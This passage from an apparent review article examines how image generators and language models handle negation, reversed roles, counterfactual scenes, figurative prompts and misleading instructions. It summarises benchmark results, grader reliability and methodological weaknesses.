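This complicates the role-reversal test because it gives a model another way to respond to word order without using the roles. If the prompt changes from "a cat chasing a mouse" to "a mouse chasing a cat", a model with this habit may just swap the animals' positions. The new picture may or may not show the mouse chasing the cat, depending on which way the animals face. A grader who only noticed that the picture had changed would wrongly credit the model with using the roles.

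Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts whose word order conflicted with the known layout of a scene. On a clock face, for example, the 9 is on the left and the 3 is on the right. The nine models placed the two things correctly in 80% to 94% of usable pictures when the prompt named them in their real left-to-right order, but in only 14% to 28% when it named them in the opposite order. GPT-Image's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 15.3%, and Nano Banana's from 93.2% to 17.6%.

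Their image-editing test is closer to role reversal. The model receives a picture of two figures, for example a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and an instruction that gives each an action or states which one acts on the other. The test measures invariance by changing the order in which the instruction names the figures while keeping its meaning the same. GPT-Image assigned the actions correctly in 94.4% of usable pictures when the instruction named the left-hand figure first, and in 79.6% when it named the right-hand figure first. For Nano Banana, the rates were 96.3% and 91.9%. These models usually assign actions correctly, at least when both figures are already in the picture, but word order still causes some errors.

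Better data helped in this case. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on about 2,000 captioned images, including mirror images with the same captions, so that word order no longer predicted the layout. Qwen-Image's accuracy on the clock-type prompts with the opposite order rose from 28.2% to 57.7%. This worked better than the attempt to teach SDXL about chases with 160 balanced pictures, possibly because mirroring a picture breaks a single association and requires no new concept.

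Prompt rewriting, which the *Lens* team call standard practice, also complicates tests of current products. Hu and colleagues measured its effect using *GenOlympiad*, a set of 801 deliberately difficult prompts, though role reversal is not one of the set's nine categories. GPT-Image-2.5 met every hard requirement in 14.9% of the tasks they could score, and in 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. A different rewriter, PromptEnhancer, made almost no difference.

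A prompt rewriter could turn "a mouse chasing a cat" into a description of a frightened cat running to the right with a determined mouse close behind. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026), a study of models that read images, similarly used GPT-4o-mini to write detailed descriptions of scenes with subject and object reversed, which Google's Gemini image model then drew. This is a sensible way to get the pictures, but it does not test whether the image model would have followed the short sentence. To test that, a tester has to turn off the rewriting, or at least record the prompt that reached the image model.

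## Image prompts that say what must not appear

The prompt "a desk without a lamp" means that the picture should have no lamp, but training captions that contain the word "lamp" usually describe pictures with a lamp. The prompt is therefore a crossed test, and it forms a minimal pair with "a desk with a lamp". It is the image-model equivalent of telling a language model what not to do.

Testing negation also avoids a problem with the role-reversal test, which a generator may fail only because it can't draw a chase. A generator that can draw a desk should be able to draw an empty one, so if a lamp appears, poor drawing skill is unlikely to be the reason.

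Training captions give a model few chances to learn what "without" means, because people usually describe what a picture shows and seldom list what it lacks. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found negation words in only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Even in those captions, the negation often had nothing to do with what the picture showed, as in one about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

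### Four traps in testing negation

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NEGT2IBENCH*, describe four ways in which a test of negation can mislead, and they designed their benchmark, NegT2IBench, to avoid them:

- A model can succeed by accident. Cups rarely fly, so a picture for "a cup that is not flying" will probably be right even if the model ignored "not". Elfatairy and colleagues had a language model choose colours, materials and positions that the objects could plausibly have.
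- A model can leave out the object. A picture of an empty street contains no wooden bench, but it is not a picture of "a non-wooden bench". NegT2IBench fails any picture that lacks an object named in the prompt.
- Longer prompts are harder with or without a negation. "A red cup with no spoon" mentions one more object than "a red cup", so a lower score could come from the extra object. NegT2IBench compares prompts that have the same number of objects and statements.
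- The grader can make the mistake. Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes report things that aren't there. NegT2IBench uses object detectors and fixed rules instead.

Each prompt makes one to four statements, with at most two positive and two negated. "A red cup" is negated as "a non-red cup", and "the backpack is above the parking meter" as "the backpack is not above the parking meter". The statements fall into six categories: colour, material, direction, distance, relative size, and which object is in front. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each of the eight combinations of positive and negated statements in each category, or 4,800 in total.

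Scoring a picture starts with a detector that finds the named objects and their outlines. Another model checks colour and material by comparing the cut-out object with each name on a short list. The rules for relations use the positions and sizes of the outlines and an estimate of each object's distance from the camera. For example, one object counts as bigger than another if its area in the picture is more than 1.05 times as large. If two objects are about the same size, "bigger than" fails and "not bigger than" passes.

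Elfatairy and colleagues checked this method against the labels that 36 people gave to 600 pictures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the detectors scored 72.0 against the majority of three annotators, while single annotators scored 65.6 against the other two. The comparison favours the detectors somewhat, because three people are a more stable standard than two, and because the team had used 140 of the 600 pictures to set the thresholds in its rules.

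### What eleven image models drew

The team tested eleven model configurations, all with publicly available weights, and generated four pictures per prompt, 211,200 in total. Nine scored lower on a single negated statement than on a single positive one, by 22.7 percentage points on average. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This old model satisfied only 36.1% of single positive statements, so it may often have avoided the forbidden feature by accident.

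Accuracy for colour fell from 85.0% on positive statements to 31.3% on negated ones. If the models had drawn "a non-red cup" the same way they drew "a red cup", they would have got at most 15% right, because 85% of those pictures had the named colour. The negation therefore had some effect. But a model that ignored the colour word would probably have scored well above 31.3%, since a cup can have many colours besides red. Mentioning a colour to rule it out seems to have made that colour more likely.

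For proximity, accuracy barely changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%, but both scores are close to what a model would get by ignoring the words about distance. The rules classify every pair of objects as either near or far, so such a model would get about half of both kinds of statement right, and slightly fewer once missing objects counted against it. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the models handled "not near" well.

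Depth was the only category in which negated statements did better than non-negated ones, at 44.0% against 41.7%. Across prompts of every length, over half of the negated depth statements that passed did so because the rules could not determine which object was in front.

Across the benchmark, 280,067 statements failed. In 41.5% of these failures, the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out. In another 25.9%, the picture did not satisfy a positive statement, and most of the rest involved missing objects or too many copies of one. Prompts with one positive and one negated statement give a fairer comparison, because both statements are checked against the same picture and prompt length is the same for both. In these prompts, violations of the negated statement made up 43% of the failures and violations of the positive one 26%.

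The models also ranked differently on negated statements. FLUX.2-dev was best on single positive statements, at 76.3%, but got only 42.6% of negated ones right. Janus-Pro-7B was best on negated statements, at 54.8%, and scored 55.2% on positive ones. Its lead may not reflect a better grasp of negation, because a model that often fails to draw requested features will also often fail to draw forbidden ones.

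### A control that never names the object

Elfatairy and colleagues note that a control prompt such as "a cup" would show how often a model avoids a colour by accident, but they did not include one. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control for whole objects, which NegT2IBench does not cover. The researchers generated pictures from 200 templated prompts, such as a description of a bathroom that ends with "no horse anywhere in the scene". They then replaced the name of the excluded object with a blank and generated the pictures again.

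With the blank, the object appeared in at most 3% of the pictures from any of the eight image models. With its name in the prompt, it appeared in 34% to 64% of pictures from the five open-weight models and 2% to 12% of those from the three closed models. For the open-weight models, excluding an object by name made it far more likely to appear. This is better evidence than a low score alone that these models respond to the noun and often not to the "no".

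The closed models did much worse on 62 negated prompts that real users had written. They drew the excluded thing in 28% to 55% of the pictures, and the open models did so in 67% to 72%. The automatic grader reported somewhat too many failures, so after a human check Huang and colleagues lowered the overall failure rate for these prompts from 60% to 51%.

Real users mostly ruled out part of the subject, as in "faceless" or "without laces", whereas the templates ruled out a separate object. Laces are more common on shoes than horses are in bathrooms. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negation without Confusion* that this kind of association determines how hard a negation is. In their examples, an image model can draw a room without bread but puts bread in "a bakery without bread". Their evidence is mainly sample pictures, though the contrast fits the difference between the templates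 and the users' prompts. If they are right, the model's learned expectation that bakeries contain bread adds to the effect of the word "bread". Huang and colleagues did not run the blank control on the users' prompts, so nobody knows how many of those shoes would have had laces anyway.

### Graders have trouble with negation too

To check whether a picture shows "a non-wooden bench", a person can ask a grader "Is the bench wooden?" and expect "no", or ask "Is the bench non-wooden?" and expect "yes". Elfatairy and colleagues tried both wordings on eight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. With the negated wording, all eight agreed less with the human annotators, by 1.3 to 18.8 points on the chance-corrected scale. Larger size helped little, as the 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 lost 16.9 points, almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter version.

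A grader that interpreted both the positive and the negated question correctly would always give them opposite answers. Qwen3-VL-32B, the most accurate of the eight, did so for 77.5% of the statements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for only 40.7%. Qwen3-VL-32B's score for agreement with people was 74.3 on positive questions, slightly better than the detectors', but 66.5 on negated ones. A tester can therefore reduce the problem by asking whether the forbidden thing is present and reversing the answer.

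Other tests show similar weaknesses. *NegVQA* (2025) found that 20 vision-language models had significant trouble with negated questions, and *FINER* (2026) found that even leading models made errors on detailed questions about things a picture didn't contain.

Measures of how well a picture matches its prompt overall can score the wrong picture higher. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that the same model had drawn for the same prompt, only one of which contained the excluded object. CLIPScore, a common measure of this kind, scored the picture with the excluded object higher in 75% of these pairs. Using CLIPScore to select training pictures could therefore make a model worse at handling negation.

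### Replacing the text encoder

One possible cause of these failures is the text encoder. If it turns "a man wearing a hat" and "a man not wearing a hat" into nearly the same numbers, the image model gets little information for distinguishing the two prompts. Several versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP. Park, Lee and colleagues created NegationCLIP by training this encoder further on 229,000 image-caption pairs in which the caption mentioned something absent from the image.

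They then put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the image model. On 107 prompts with negations, the share of pictures that showed the subject and left out what the prompt excluded rose from 29.5% to 44.9%. In SDXL, the share rose from 30.8% to 42.1%.

Elfatairy and colleagues found almost no benefit when they tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same encoder. The model's overall accuracy on NegT2IBench rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, a difference that chance could explain. Its accuracy on single negated statements rose from 44.1% to 44.3%.

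The two teams tested different kinds of negation. NegationCLIP's developers used prompts such as "a street with no lights" and "a dog not running", while NegT2IBench includes phrases such as "non-red". The grader may also matter. The developers used mPLUG, an older vision-language model that agreed least with people among the eight graders in the NegT2IBench study, scoring 16.0. The NegT2IBench comparison is also flawed, because the two versions of Stable Diffusion ran with different settings for how strongly the prompt steers the picture.

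Elfatairy and colleagues suggest that a better encoder helps only if the image model can use the distinction between "red" and "not red". In both experiments, the image model had learned to generate images from the old encoder's output and received no training on the new encoder's output.

### Failing to remove something and reversing the instruction

The largest test of negation so far is T2I-NSI, from November 2026. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used language models to write about 760,000 pairs of positive and negated prompts, and generated pictures for a subset of about 152,000. Some pairs negate an object, and others an attribute, a relation or a combination of these. For each pair, they compute a negation sensitivity index (NSI):

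NSI = R(positive) − R(negated)

R is a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the thing in question appears in a picture. It is the median of the scores from three graders: CLIP, an object detector, and a model that answers questions about pictures. Because the graders have trouble with negation themselves, Gautam and colleagues give them only positive descriptions. For the prompt "an unlit lamp", the graders score how clearly a lit lamp appears.

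Suppose a picture scores 0.9 if it has a lamp and 0.1 if it doesn't. The index then separates some kinds of behaviour but not others:

| Picture for "a desk with a lamp" | Picture for "a desk without a lamp" | NSI |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | No lamp | 0.8 |
| Lamp | Lamp | 0 |
| No lamp | No lamp | 0 |
| No lamp | Lamp | −0.8 |

An index of 0 can mean that the model ignored the negation or that it never draws lamps, so Gautam and colleagues also classify each pair by its two scores. Unlike κ in SemVarBench, the index is negative when a model reverses the instruction.

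These are the results for three open models and three closed ones. A clear success means R was at least 0.7 for the positive prompt and at most 0.3 for the negated one.

| Image model | NSI | Thing clearly present in both pictures | Clear success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 16.9% | 0.03% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 13.0% | 0.06% |
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 15.5% | 0.29% |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.027 | 19.3% | 0% |
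| Nano Banana | 0.090 | 7.7% | 1.95% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 11.4% | 1.58% |

The closed models received between 228 and 1,200 pairs each, written by a different language model. All of Midjourney's pairs used words such as "no" and "not". GPT-Image-1.5 averaged 0.093, and the open models averaged 0.027 on the same pairs.

The automatic scores understate the success rates. CLIP gave most pictures a score of about 0.6 whatever they showed, so a median of 0.7 usually required high scores from both other graders. As a result, 62% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model, fell into none of the clear categories. In a sample of 600 pairs of pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, human judges counted 6.2% as clear successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic scores. But the judges also saw the thing the prompt excluded in 87.3% of the negated pictures, so grading errors alone don't explain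 the failure.

All three open models did best when the negated prompt used an antonym, such as "dirty" for "clean". For FLUX.2, the index was 0.058 for antonyms, 0.029 for prefixes such as "un-", and 0.027 for words such as "no". This may be because "dirty" names something the model can draw.

Models almost never reversed an instruction. The automatic scores showed a reversal in only 5 of about 456,000 cases from the open models, and in none from the closed ones. These scores could hardly have shown many, because a reversal required R to be at most 0.3 for the positive prompt, and very few pictures scored that low. Human judges found 3 reversals in 600 pairs, which is more convincing evidence that reversals are rare.

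This is compatible with NegT2IBench, where 41.5% of the failed statements showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden, because NegT2IBench judges each picture separately, whereas a reversal in T2I-NSI depends on two pictures. A model that draws a red cup for both "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" violates the negated prompt, but it hasn't reversed the instruction. To do that, it would have to respond to the negation in the wrong direction, drawing a red cup only when told not to. The usual failure is that the negation has too little effect to keep the named thing out of the picture.

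### How prompt rewriting hides the problem

Some of the closed models' advantage may come from language models that rewrite the prompt. Huang and colleagues examined two rewriters. Ideogram's rewriter removed the excluded object's name from 95% of the template prompts with negations, so the image model never received the word. Qwen-Image's rewriter almost always kept the name and stated that the object was absent.

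When the five open models generated pictures from Ideogram's rewritten prompts, the share containing the excluded object fell from 34–64% to 7–11%. Qwen's rewriter reduced the rate by less for four of the models and raised it from 64% to 81% for Qwen-Image.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues took prompts in which a character only thinks about something, such as a boy remembering a lost toy robot, and added a sentence saying that the thing should not appear in the image. With GPT-Image-1.5, the added sentence cut the share of pictures that showed the thing from 89% to 14%. With the open models, which received the exact text, the share went from 86% to 85%. GPT-Image-1.5 rewrites prompts internally without showing the new version, so its improvement could come from the image model, the rewriter or both.

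## Image prompts that contradict what is usual

When someone types "a butterfly is in a bee's hive", an image generator often draws a butterfly on a flower. The prompt is counterfactual, meaning that it contradicts a pattern the model has learned, in this case that butterflies in photographs usually sit on flowers. It contains no negation or tricky word order. Prompts that reverse the usual roles, such as a mouse chasing a cat, are a special case of counterfactual prompts.

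A wrong picture of butterflies in a hive could also mean that the model can't draw the inside of a hive. Testers can check this with a matched ordinary scene, such as bees in a hive. If the model draws that correctly, and can also draw butterflies, then it can draw every part of the scene it got wrong. It may still have failed because the unusual combination needs a pose or layout it has rarely had to draw.

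### Conflicts between a word and another word's usual setting

*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the butterfly problem a contextual contradiction. By its definition, one concept contextually contradicts another if the model associates the first with something incompatible with the second. For example, people can cry at Disneyland, but a model that associates Disneyland with happiness may have trouble drawing someone crying there.

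They looked for these associations in attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a prompt influences each part of the picture. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also a moon, which the prompt didn't mention. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the woman's hand, but "writing" had more influence, and the model drew her with a pen. These are single examples, and a map of a word's influence doesn't show what the model would have drawn without that word.

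Huberman and colleagues had GPT-4o grade pictures on a scale from 20 to 100. The image model FLUX.1-dev scored 93.5 on simple, ordinary prompts, 57.2 on 40 contradictory prompts, and 44.3 on 100 especially hard prompts from an older collection of scenes that defy common sense. The ordinary prompts described different scenes from the contradictory ones, so the gap alone doesn't show why the model failed.

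A second experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Image models settle the layout of a picture in the first few steps of removing noise and add the details later. When the prompt was "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the early steps already contained a night sky and a moon, and the later steps could not undo them. Huberman and colleagues then started the picture with a dog and a bird and switched to the full prompt after a few steps. The scene stayed in daylight, and the dog and bird turned into a wolf and a bat.

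FLUX's score rose from 57.2 to 66.2 on the 40 contradictory prompts and from 44.3 to 62.1 on the 100 hard ones when GPT-4o chose the substitutes and when to switch. Huberman and colleagues had not retrained the image model, so it must have been able to draw some of the scenes it had failed on. But they traced a third of the remaining failures they analysed to the image model's limits, such as its difficulty with an empty swimming pool. Most of the others came from a badly chosen substitute.

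### Three versions of each scene

The benchmark CF-World provides the matched scenes that this work lacks. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, named their paper after Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that learns to expect food whenever the farmer comes, until the farmer comes to kill it. CF-World has 1,092 scenarios based on middle-school physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each scenario has three prompts:

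- an ordinary prompt, which describes a scene under the real laws of nature or society
- a stated-result prompt, which changes a law and describes what the scene would then look like
- a law-only prompt, which changes the same law but leaves the result for the model to work out

In one scenario, a person would ordinarily be wading in a swimming pool. The altered law makes the surface tension of water infinitely strong, so the expected result is a person walking on top of the water.

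Google's language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote the candidate scenarios from textbook principles. Five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 of them and kept those that at least two reviewers approved. This rule was lenient, and the pool scenario is flawed because its altered version still asks for a person "wading", which means walking through water. A picture of someone waist-deep therefore fits that word even though it breaks the altered law.

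### How a picture gets its score

Gemini-3-Pro also wrote questions for judging each picture, in three groups. Questions about image quality have a total weight of 1 to 3, the question about the main result has a weight of 12 to 16, and questions about whether the rest of the scene fits have a total weight of 7 to 9. A grader answers each question with a number from 0 to 1, and the picture's score is the weighted average:

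score = sum of (weight × answer) / sum of weights

Suppose the weights are 2 for quality, 14 for whether the person stands on the water, and 8 for whether the surroundings fit the altered law. A sharp picture of a person waist-deep in an ordinary pool would get 1 for quality and 0 for the rest, so it would score 2/24, or 0.08. If the person stood on the water but the surroundings only half fitted the altered law, an equally sharp picture would score (2 + 14 + 4)/24, or 0.83. Because pictures can get partial credit, an average of 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of them were right.

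If the model's ordinary picture scores below 0.5, the scores for both altered versions become zero. This rule guards against accidental success. One poor ordinary picture in the study showed a water droplet hanging in the air for no reason, which would have looked like a correct answer if the altered law had removed gravity. Lei and colleagues chose 0.5 after comparing several thresholds with human judgements of 150 pictures. At 0.5, the rule agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether the main subjects were recognisable.

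When a model fails the ordinary picture, the rule adds two zeros to the averages, so a model that draws badly loses points on the altered scenes as well. It would be fairer to leave the scenario out.

### What the models scored

Lei and colleagues tested 14 image models. These are the scores of seven, with Gemini-3-Pro as the grader.

| Image model | Ordinary | Stated result | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|
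| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

All 14 models scored highest on the ordinary prompts and lowest on the law-only prompts. When the prompt stated an unusual result, scores fell much less for the closed models (the first three in the table and an earlier Nano Banana) than for the open ones.

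The zeros for failed ordinary pictures can't explain the whole drop. Qwen-Image averaged 0.80 on ordinary prompts, so at most 40% of its ordinary pictures could have scored below 0.5. Even in that case, on the remaining scenarios its stated-result score would be about 0.37 below its ordinary score.

Different grading instructions probably explain some of the score gap between ordinary pictures and altered scenes. Gemini-3-Pro was instructed to give an ordinary picture full marks if it conveyed the main idea, but to check altered scenes carefully because models often draw normal objects instead. The stated-result and law-only pictures had the same instructions, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

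Graders can also have learned expectations. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, showed 16 vision-language models pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears, and asked in that case how many ears there were. The models were right for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones, while people stayed near 98% on both. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Warning them that the pictures might be altered raised their accuracy on the altered ones only to 53.8%. A grader with this weakness could reject a picture that correctly follows an unusual prompt.

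Lei and colleagues noticed the opposite error in early trials of a second grader, Qwen3-VL, which sometimes gave high scores to ordinary-looking pictures when the prompt called for an altered scene, so they told it to look for flaws. They also had two people score 1,000 pictures. Gemini-3-Pro's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.71 out of 1 overall but 0.58 on stated-result pictures, where Qwen3-VL reached 0.70. Qwen3-VL gave Nano Banana Pro a stated-result score of 0.67, lower than Gemini-3-Pro's 0.76. Both graders still ranked that model first on all three kinds of prompt and put the four closed models ahead of the ten open ones on the altered scenes.

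Models that drew ordinary scenes well generally also did better on altered ones. With Gemini-3-Pro as the grader, the 14 models ranked in almost the same order on ordinary prompts and stated-result prompts. Lei and colleagues suggest that a model with stronger knowledge of ordinary scenes may be less able to depart from them, but their example depends on the grader. With Qwen3-VL, Qwen-Image beat FLUX.2-dev on ordinary prompts and lost to it on stated-result prompts. With Gemini-3-Pro, FLUX.2-dev was ahead on both.

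### Why the law-only prompts also test reasoning

The law-only prompt for the swimming pool doesn't state that the person is on top of the water. A model has to infer this before drawing it, so a wrong picture may come from a reasoning failure rather than from ignoring the instruction. The stated-result prompts are a better test of instruction following alone because they describe the scene the picture should show.

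The gap between the two scores roughly measures how much the missing description matters. Nano Banana Pro lost 0.09, or 12% of its stated-result score. GPT-Image-1.5 lost 24%, and Qwen-Image lost 39%.

In some systems, a language model does the reasoning before the image model starts. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, gave image models pictures of cards with a printed question and an empty answer box, along with a fixed instruction to complete the task. Qwen-Image-2.1 answered none of them correctly. With a prompt rewriter, which often put the answer into the prompt, it got 86.0% right. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, it again got none right. GPT-Image-2.5 got 98.0% right, but users can't turn off its rewriter.

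Drawing an altered world is a different task from writing an answer in a box, but rewriting also helps most with ordinary image prompts when something has to be inferred. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) measured the share of a prompt's requirements that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium met. Rewriting raised it from 37.7% to 50.8% on prompts that left something to infer, and from 69.3% to 72.1% on prompts that only needed more detail. The closed models' high law-only scores may therefore be due in large part to the language models that work with them.

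BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that writes out its reasoning before it draws, scored higher than BAGEL on both law-only prompts (0.26 compared with 0.15) and stated-result prompts (0.42 compared with 0.29). The gain was larger on the stated-result prompts, which already gave the result, so some of the improvement may come simply from having a more explicit text to draw from. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) raises this problem for all such comparisons, since rewriting a prompt improves the same scores without any claim about reasoning. The same doubt applies to *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), where writing out thoughts first raised scores on another set of reasoning prompts by 6.1 points out of 100 for BAGEL and 7.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image.

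### Three attempts to find the cause

Lei and colleagues ran three follow-up experiments on the ten open models, with Qwen3-VL as the grader.

**Symbolic rules.** To make the drawing easier, Lei and colleagues wrote 198 prompts about simple symbols that obey one of 33 rules. Each rule had ordinary and altered versions, such as gravity that points down, left, right or up. The ten models averaged 0.38 on the ordinary rules and 0.33 on the altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. If learned expectations were the main obstacle, the ordinary rules should have been much easier. The result suggests more that the models have difficulty applying rules in general. Lei and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation.

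One test took 113 pairs of concepts that seldom appear together and matched each with a common pair. No rule was involved. Models scored from 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and from 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. Unfamiliar combinations cause errors, but the models drew most of them well.

A variant of the stated-result prompts kept the altered law but replaced the name of the key object or attribute with a descriptive phrase. If the word "butterfly" leads a model to add flowers, for example, a description of an insect with large patterned wings might do so less. All ten models improved, but by only 0.01 to 0.09.

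Five of the ten models gained 0.02 or less. When Lei and colleagues repeated the main experiment with five different random starting points, a model's stated-result score typically varied by 0.005 to 0.023, so gains this small could be chance for any one model. It is unlikely to be chance that all ten gained, and FLUX.2-dev's gain of 0.09 is well outside that range. But a description may also tell the model more about how the thing should look, which would help even if the name caused no interference.

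Lei and colleagues conclude that models can't separate what they know about the world from its usual scenes, and that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck. This may be right for the law-only prompts, but it is less convincing for the stated-result prompts, where the model doesn't need to work out the rule's effect. With the same grader, the ten models averaged 0.80 on ordinary prompts and 0.35 on stated-result prompts, and using descriptions instead of names recovered only about 0.04 of that loss. Even FLUX.2-dev recovered less than a quarter of its own loss. The names of individual things seem to be a small part of the problem, although the models could still have strong expectations about whole scenes.

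Lei and colleagues also argue that expectations attach to particular words in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise, and lie deeper in unified models, which handle text and images in one network. The gains hardly support this, since they averaged 0.045 for the four diffusion models and 0.032 for the six unified ones, and a unified model, Show-o2, had the second-largest gain.

A useful control that is missing would be to delete the altered law from a stated-result prompt and leave only the visible result, such as a person walking on top of the water in a swimming pool. If the scores rose sharply, the obstacle would be the sentence about the law; otherwise, it would be the unusual scene itself.

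### Figures of speech drawn literally

In the prompt "the island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", the dragon describes the island's shape and should not appear as an animal. Figurative prompts like this one therefore test for a different correlate than the butterfly prompt does. A model that drew everything a prompt named would put the butterfly in the hive, but would also put a dragon on the island.

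In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) collected 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and tested five image models on 193 of them. GPT-5.5 answered four questions about each picture. More than 70% of the pictures got full marks for showing the intended subject, for being coherent and for conveying the figurative meaning. Only 33.6% got full marks for leaving out the comparison object, and 57.9% got one of the two lowest marks on that question.

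Many pictures must therefore have both conveyed the meaning and shown the literal object. An illustrator might do the same on purpose, so a visible dragon doesn't prove that the model missed the comparison. The overall scores ranged only from 77.4 for DALL-E 2, which dates from 2022, to 79.3 for Grok Imagine, so they are a poor guide to which model is best.

Ma and colleagues then had a language model add a note to each prompt saying which thing was the subject and which was only a comparison. The average score on the question about the comparison object, marked from 0 to 3, rose by 1.08. A general warning against adding unnecessary objects did not change this score. As with the wolf and the bat, the image models could draw many of these scenes correctly when given the right help.

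A common way of grading pictures would miss this failure. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write questions about the things each prompt mentioned, then check the pictures for those things. On these questions, 168 of 200 pictures got full marks, and the results barely correlated with scores that took figurative meaning into account. A model trained to do well on such questions could become more literal.

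In *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) ran an object detector on pictures generated from 1,576 English similes. The detector found the comparison object, which should not appear in the picture, in 30% of pictures from the best of five models and 61% of those from Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image was the only one of the five with a large language model as its text encoder, so a more capable encoder does not guarantee a better reading of a simile.

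Wang and colleagues warn that an object's absence from the image doesn't prove understanding either. Given their example prompt "a man is eating bread as hard as stone", a model that ignored the last four words would pass by drawing soft bread and no stone. A tester would therefore also have to check that the bread looks hard. A matched literal prompt, such as "a man is eating very hard bread", would show whether the model can draw hard bread at all, but neither study included such prompts.

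## Giving a language model a different instruction for the same input

Unlike most prompts for image generators, a prompt for a language model often has two parts, an instruction and some material to apply it to, such as a question or a film review. A tester can therefore change only the instruction and see whether the answer changes as asked. The correlate here is the material itself, because in training a given kind of material usually comes with one task. Multiple-choice questions, for example, nearly always come with a request for the right answer.

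Suppose the question is "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and the options are (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth.

| Instruction | Model that follows the instruction | Model that ignores it and answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose the correct option" | B | B |
| "Choose an incorrect option" | A, C or D | B |

Both models answer B under the ordinary instruction. Under the unusual one, only the model that ignores the instruction still answers B. But a model that picked letters at random would also avoid B three times out of four, so the most informative questions are those the model gets right under the ordinary instruction, because it evidently knows which answer to avoid.

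### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran an early version of this experiment. Their models are long outdated, but later studies still build on the design. The material was a pair of sentences, and the intended task was inference, which means deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompts of four main kinds:

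- instructive prompts, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence
- misleading prompts, which ask for something else, such as whether the text is sports news
- irrelevant prompts, such as a remark about boiling fish flakes for too long
- empty prompts, which contain only the two sentences

Webson and Pavlick tested ALBERT, several versions of T5 and T0, and GPT-3, which was the largest at 175 billion parameters. In most runs, the models also received labelled examples. The smaller models trained on between 4 and 256 examples, and GPT-3 had 16 in its prompt. Webson and Pavlick scored the answers as answers to the inference task, whatever the prompt asked for.

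Webson and Pavlick found that models learned about as fast with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. GPT-3 did about equally well with instructive, irrelevant and misleading prompts, and did clearly worse only with empty ones. They concluded that good results with proper instructions are weak evidence that a model understands those instructions as people do.

The labelled examples complicate this conclusion. All the labels came from the inference task, so a model told to look for paraphrases could have learned to do inference from the labels. The results without examples are stronger evidence. T0++, the version of T0 with the most training on instructions, got 78% of the inference answers right both when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatical and when it gave one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would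 have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

The models did respond to the meaning of some words in the prompt. When ALBERT had to answer "no" for sentences that followed from the premise and "yes" for those that didn't, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower than with the normal answers. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with yes-or-no answers than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog". The answer words affected performance more than the task description did.

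Webson and Pavlick also considered whether the models had understood the instructions but ignored them. They argued that a model that ignored its prompt entirely would do equally well with every kind of prompt, whereas these models did worse with empty prompts and often with misleading ones. This result shows that the models didn't ignore their prompts entirely, but a model could still understand an instruction and give it too little weight.

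### People given the same prompts

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested Webson and Pavlick's earlier assumption that people would do badly at inference if the instruction was irrelevant or misleading. The study collected 597 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded 93 from people who finished implausibly fast. Each person answered one test question and then four control questions, so that no earlier question could influence the test answer.

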